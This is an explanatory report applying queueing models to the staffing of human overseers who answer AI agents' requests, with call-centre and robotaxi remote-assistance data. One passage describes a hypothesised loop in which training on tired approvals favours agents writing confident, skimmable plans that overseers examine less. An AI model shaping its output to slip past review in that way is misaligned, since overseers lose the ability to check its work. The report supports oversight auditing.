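The extra people could allow everyone to take breaks instead of having longer pauses between requests. With all 148 overseers on duty, each has about 33 seconds between requests. If 137 were on duty while the other 11 rested, everyone would get about four and a half minutes off in every hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. In the call centre that Gans and colleagues describe, people took calls for only half the working day. Breaks would leave more requests waiting, and the studies above don't compare breaks with longer pauses. Breaks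 seem the better choice if fatigue is the main problem, because it's hard to rest for 33 seconds at a time.

### When hurried answers come back

Poor answers can also lengthen the queue. An agent that gets a vague or mistaken reply may soon get stuck again and send another request. If this happens more often when overseers hurry, a busy team can become unable to catch up.

Suppose that 12% of hurried answers lead to a repeat request that takes as long as the original, while unhurried answers never do. At a load of 125, about 125 new requests arrive every three minutes. If all 137 overseers are hurrying, they answer 137 requests in that time, but about 16 come back, so they settle only 121. The queue grows, which gives them more reason to hurry. Under the standard model, the same pool would have 12 more people than the load requires.

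Waiting agents make no new requests, so the queue would eventually level off at around 220 agents. Each request would wait nearly five minutes, and every overseer would be permanently busy and hurrying. Temporary help could clear the backlog, but another would probably form, because about a fifth of requests find every overseer busy even in normal operation. A pool of 148 overseers does recover, because it settles 130 requests every three minutes, but the queue shrinks by only five in that time instead of 23.

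More generally, if a share q of hurried answers come back, the pool can work off a queue only if

s(1 − q) > R

which means that R/s, the utilisation without repeats, must be below 1 − q. Under the plain square-root rule, the spare share of capacity is roughly β/√R, so larger pools tolerate fewer repeats. With β = 1, the limit on q is about 9% for 10,000 agents, 5% for 30,000 and 0.9% for a million. An 85% ceiling keeps the limit at 15% or more at any size, which is an argument for a ceiling even if the manager cares only about waiting times.

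Hurrying also saves some time, and it increases capacity if it cuts the average time per answer by a larger percentage than the percentage of answers that come back. The hospital's transport staff saved only about 3% when their load rose by a fifth. Overseers can probably save much more by skipping the reading, but then more of their answers are likely to be wrong.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kc and Terwiesch hypothesise that tired staff make errors that lead to more work and longer stays. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers feel they must review an agent's whole output again after every correction, because the agent may have changed other parts too. A repeat review can therefore take as much work as the first. But these repeats happen only when someone finds a mistake, so a low number of them can mean either good answers or careless approvals.

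Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop that would not show up in the queue. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, this training would favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed plans, which overseers would then examine even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, without an observed case. In a pool of overseers, reviews would get shorter and the load would fall, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

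### Testing overseers with planted errors

To set her own ceiling, the manager needs to measure the quality of decisions directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other things, planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the overseers catch. The manager can then compare catch rates at different levels of utilisation. Ideally, she would run some shifts with 137 overseers and others with 157, so that busy periods don't just coincide with difficult requests.

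To distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%, she needs about 200 planted errors at each staffing level. Ten thousand agents send 2,500 requests an hour, so if 1% of requests are planted errors, she would have enough for two levels after 16 hours. With 1,000 agents it would take 160 hours. She should also run the comparison for several weeks, since the damage in the surgery unit followed a week of overwork.

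Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether overseers spend longer on more complicated requests. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to perform well on it. Overseers who fear for their jobs may learn to recognise the planted errors and read everything else as carelessly as before.

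If overseers catch clearly fewer errors at 91% utilisation than at 80%, the manager has a good reason to employ 157 of them. If they miss just as many at both levels, hiring more people won't help, and she should look at their training, the information they get with each request, or whether a person can judge these requests at all.

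## Comparing the rule with pools that already operate

A manager of a running pool can check the square-root rule against its records. She calculates the pool's actual margin multiple, uses the model to predict how long requests should wait, and compares the prediction with the recorded waits.

### Auditing a pool

Suppose the insurance company has 110 overseers on duty for all ten departments. The manager looks at the hour from ten to eleven on 20 weekdays. In those 20 hours the log shows 40,000 requests and 2,000 hours of handling time, so the load R is 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100. The implied margin multiple is

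β = (s − R)/√R = (110 − 100)/10 = 1

A single hour's log would be too short. With 2,000 requests, the estimated load has a standard error of about three overseers, so a pool with a true β of 1 could easily appear to have a β of 0.7 or 1.3. With 40,000 requests, the standard error of β falls to 0.07. The manager should also estimate the load separately for different times of day. If the load is 90 in the morning and 110 in the afternoon, the daily average still gives β = 1, although the queue grows all afternoon.

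For 110 overseers and a load of 100, the Erlang C formula predicts that 24% of requests wait, for an average of 18 seconds. If about 45% of the logged requests waited, that share corresponds to a β of about 0.6, so the pool performs as if it had four fewer overseers. Four overseers may in fact be missing, but two other problems would have almost the same effect.

| Situation | Share of requests that wait | Mean wait of those that wait | Requests open with overseers while others wait |
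|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 24% | 18 s | 110 |
| Four overseers are away | 45% | 30 s | 106 |
| Each request takes 7 seconds longer than the log shows | 45% | 31 s | 106 |
| Requests arrive in batches of four | 44% | 44 s | 110 |

The length of the waits helps to identify batches. In a large pool, requests that have to wait do so for roughly

(D + c_s²)/2 × handling time ÷ (s − R)

on average, where D is the variance-to-mean ratio of arrivals and c_s is the coefficient of variation of handling times. Batches of four have D = 4, which makes these waits about two and a half times as long as the standard model predicts.

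The last column gives a more direct check. Whenever a request is waiting, all 110 overseers should have one open. If the log shows only 106 open requests, either four people are away or overseers are doing work that isn't logged, such as writing up a decision after closing the request. Both look the same in the log, so the manager has to find out what the overseers were doing.

Less waiting than predicted also needs an explanation. Requests may be arriving at more regular intervals than random ones would, which is harmless. But agents may also be giving up before anyone answers, or overseers may be approving requests faster when they see a queue.

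### A year of calls to a bank

The audit assumes that the formulas describe real pools reasonably well. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) tested several of the formulas in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, using a record of every call to an Israeli bank's call centre in 1999. About 450,000 callers asked to speak to a person, and about a fifth of them hung up before anyone answered. The centre was small, with at most 13 regular servers, five servers for Internet customers and one supervisor.

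The assumption of independent arrivals held up well. Within six-minute blocks, calls arrived almost exactly as a Poisson process. With about 48,000 calls from two months, a statistical test detected a departure from it, but only a tiny one.

The arrival rate was harder to predict. Brown and colleagues rejected a model in which it depended only on the time of day, the day of the week and the type of customer. Adding the previous day's volume removed about half of the squared error in predicting the daily level. Even so, forecasts for a quarter-hour had a coefficient of variation of 16% at midday and 25% in the early morning and late evening. An error of 16% outweighs random fluctuations once the load exceeds about 40, which is more than this centre could handle. Brown and colleagues expected forecasts for larger centres to be more accurate.

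Handling times were very close to lognormal, meaning their logarithms followed a bell curve, rather than exponential. In November and December the mean was 201 seconds, the standard deviation 248 and the median 124. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 201 and a median of 139. By a standard approximation, the extra variation makes the average wait 26% longer than it would be with exponential handling times.

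The recorded handling times were also misleading. From January to October, 7% of calls lasted less than ten seconds. The centre's manager found that servers were hanging up on callers to get extra rest, and acted to stop it in October. In the last two months, only 2% of calls were that short, and the average call lasted 200 seconds instead of 185. Planning with the earlier average would probably have underestimated the load. Overseers who dismiss requests unread would distort the records in the same way, so anyone auditing a pool should check the shortest handling times before averaging them.

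The formulas for waiting had mixed results. The classical Khintchine–Pollaczek formula makes the mean wait proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ) for a given number of servers, but data from 3,867 hours did not fit it. Brown and colleagues explain that the formula doesn't suit a queue that callers can leave.

The Erlang A model did better. It extends the standard M/M/s queue by giving each caller an exponentially distributed limit on how long they will wait. It predicted the delay probability very well except in the quietest and busiest hours. In the quietest hours, more callers waited than the model predicted, probably because idle servers did not always answer at once. At moderate and heavy loads, it slightly overestimated the mean wait and the share of callers who hung up.

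The model fitted well even though its assumptions about handling times and patience were both wrong. Approximations from the same square-root theory for large pools with impatient callers also fitted well, despite the centre's small size.

The study does not test the square-root rule itself. The records did not include the number of servers on duty, so Brown and colleagues estimated it indirectly. They also compared averages over groups of 45 hours, which can hide large errors in single hours. Because so many callers hung up, the data can't show how well the Erlang C formula works for agents that wait as long as necessary. A company that wants to audit its pool should record who is available at each moment, since it may not be able to reconstruct this later.

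### Robotaxis that ask for advice

The nearest public case of people answering machines' requests is remote assistance for driverless taxis. When it is unclear how to proceed, a Waymo car can request advice from a remote assistant, and its software may use or reject that advice. The assistants respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, so they work much like the overseers in the queueing model. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week.

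These figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Even if they were never idle, they could spend an average of only 1 minute 46 seconds on each ride.

Estimating the load, R, requires assuming a margin multiple, β. If β is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, then R + √R = 70, so R is about 62 and each vehicle takes up about 2% of one assistant's time. A fleet three times as large would have a load of 186 and need about 200 assistants, compared with 210 if staffing grew in proportion to the fleet. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β. In the last row, assistants are busy only 30% of the time.

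| Assumed β | Load | Share of an assistant's time per vehicle | Assistants for 9,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 2.2% | 205 |
| 1 | 62 | 2.1% | 200 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8% | 191 |
| 10.7 | 21 | 0.7% | 148 |

The public figures do not show which row is closest to the truth, because Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long each request takes to answer. With β = 1, each car could be sending a request that takes five minutes to answer every four hours, or one that takes 30 seconds every 24 minutes.

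The number of cars on the road is also missing, because Waymo does not disclose it (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). If half the fleet is parked at a given moment, each working car needs twice as much help as the table suggests. Demand for taxis also varies through the day, so if there really are about 70 assistants at every hour, β must be much higher in the quiet hours than in the busy ones.

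The assistants may not form a single pool either. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) lists four centres: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. If the centres were equal in size and each had its own queue and a β of 1, their total load would be 55 instead of 62. At least some of the work is separate, because a team based only in the United States handles crashes and similar incidents.

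Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* quotes a letter in which Waymo calls the four sites "geographically redundant". If this means that any three of the sites, assumed equal in size, could carry the whole load, then the load is at most about 52 and β is at least 2.4. The margin would have to cover the loss of a site as well as random fluctuations in requests.

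The fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. That is about 60 vehicles per assistant if there are still 70 assistants, but their number may have changed too. With β = 1 and the same load per vehicle as in February, the larger fleet would need between 92 and 103 assistants.

### What seven companies told a senator

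In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked for much of what an audit needs, including how often vehicles request help, how many assistants work at each site and how long a vehicle waits for a human to respond. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

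The inquiry did obtain the locations of assistants, their driving qualifications and some network delays. Only Waymo had assistants overseas, and they made up about half of its total. The average time a signal took to travel one way between the vehicle and the assistant ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. These figures do not include any wait for an assistant to become free, so a company could report a delay of 150 milliseconds even if its cars waited minutes for an answer.

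In their letters, the companies avoided the question about waiting. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave no waiting time, but said that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responded. A stopped truck may be safe, but it still needs an answer before it can deliver its load. Motional said it evaluates assistants partly by how quickly they connect to a vehicle and resolve its request. It therefore appears to have the records needed to calculate both waits and handling times, but it gave no values. May Mobility described the frequency of requests as confidential and constantly changing, and argued that such figures could mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way.

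The number of people on a schedule is a poor measure of how many are working, because some will be on break. May Mobility disclosed that its assistants get 80 minutes of breaks, including lunch, in a shift of eight and a quarter hours. If the insurance company gave the same breaks, 110 people on the schedule would mean an average of only 92 at work, too few for a load of 100.

According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% in 2026. Assistants now deal with quite different problems, so a handling time measured in 2022 could be badly out of date. The percentages don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

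Even complete data on waiting would not measure whether the advice was right. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, though every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that the senator has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry and is working on legislation.

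### An estimate for all driving in the United States

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) uses the Erlang C formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. The estimate is 19,072 operators if vehicles make one request per 397 hours of driving and each request takes five minutes.

Goodall started from the busiest hours on a Friday, when about 25.3 million vehicles are on the road during the day shift and 17.7 million during the night shift. At the assumed rates, these vehicles create loads of about 5,310 and 3,720. Because a car might need help urgently, Goodall wanted it to be left without help no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated, and estimated that rate from airline pilots' medical emergencies. This limit allows only about one request in 11,000 to wait.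 The two shifts together then need 9,536 operators. Goodall doubled that number to cover days off, so 19,072 is the number employed, and no more than about 5,600 would be on duty at once.

This margin corresponds to a β of about 3.8 but makes up only about 5% of the operators. Goodall found that tightening the target failure rate from one in 100 per hour to one in a billion adds 6.3% to the staff. The assumptions about requests affect the total far more. If each request took one minute instead of five, the total would be 4,074 operators, and at ten minutes it would be 37,538. With five-minute requests every 44 hours, it would be 166,328.

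The request rate is the weakest input because it dates from 2018 and counts disengagements rather than requests for help. Goodall took it from Waymo's reports on tests in California, where a disengagement meant that the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over. Waymo averaged 17,847 kilometres between disengagements, or 397 hours at the national average speed of 45 kilometres an hour. Goodall used this figure for lack of a better one, and warned that future vehicles might ask for help more often.

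Waymo's staffing suggests that they do. With Goodall's inputs, 3,000 vehicles driving continuously would create a load of only 0.63, and six operators on duty would meet even the strict target. Waymo has about 70. If its β is 1, its cars take up about 100 times as much human time as Goodall assumed, probably partly because cars now ask for advice in situations that would not have counted as disengagements. Waymo may also keep more assistants than the formula requires. Either way, the figure of 19,072 is more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast.

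Goodall also tested an emergency that puts an extra million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour of the night shift. The load rises by about 6%, which uses up most of the margin. About 57% of requests then wait, but the mean wait is only eight seconds. The short wait depends on the extra vehicles needing help independently of one another and at the usual rate.

The outcome is very different when everyone needs help at once. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considered a manhunt in which the authorities disabled automated driving and every car on the road in Boston needed a remote driver. Those 147,000 cars would far outnumber the 19,072 operators for the whole country, less than a third of whom would be on duty.

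Outsiders can't use the measurements given earlier to audit the pools that oversee AI agents, because none of those measurements includes requests per agent-hour. A company could allow an audit by publishing four numbers for each half-hour: the requests received, the hours overseers spent on them, the overseers on duty and the share of requests that waited. It could do this without revealing what the agents were working on.
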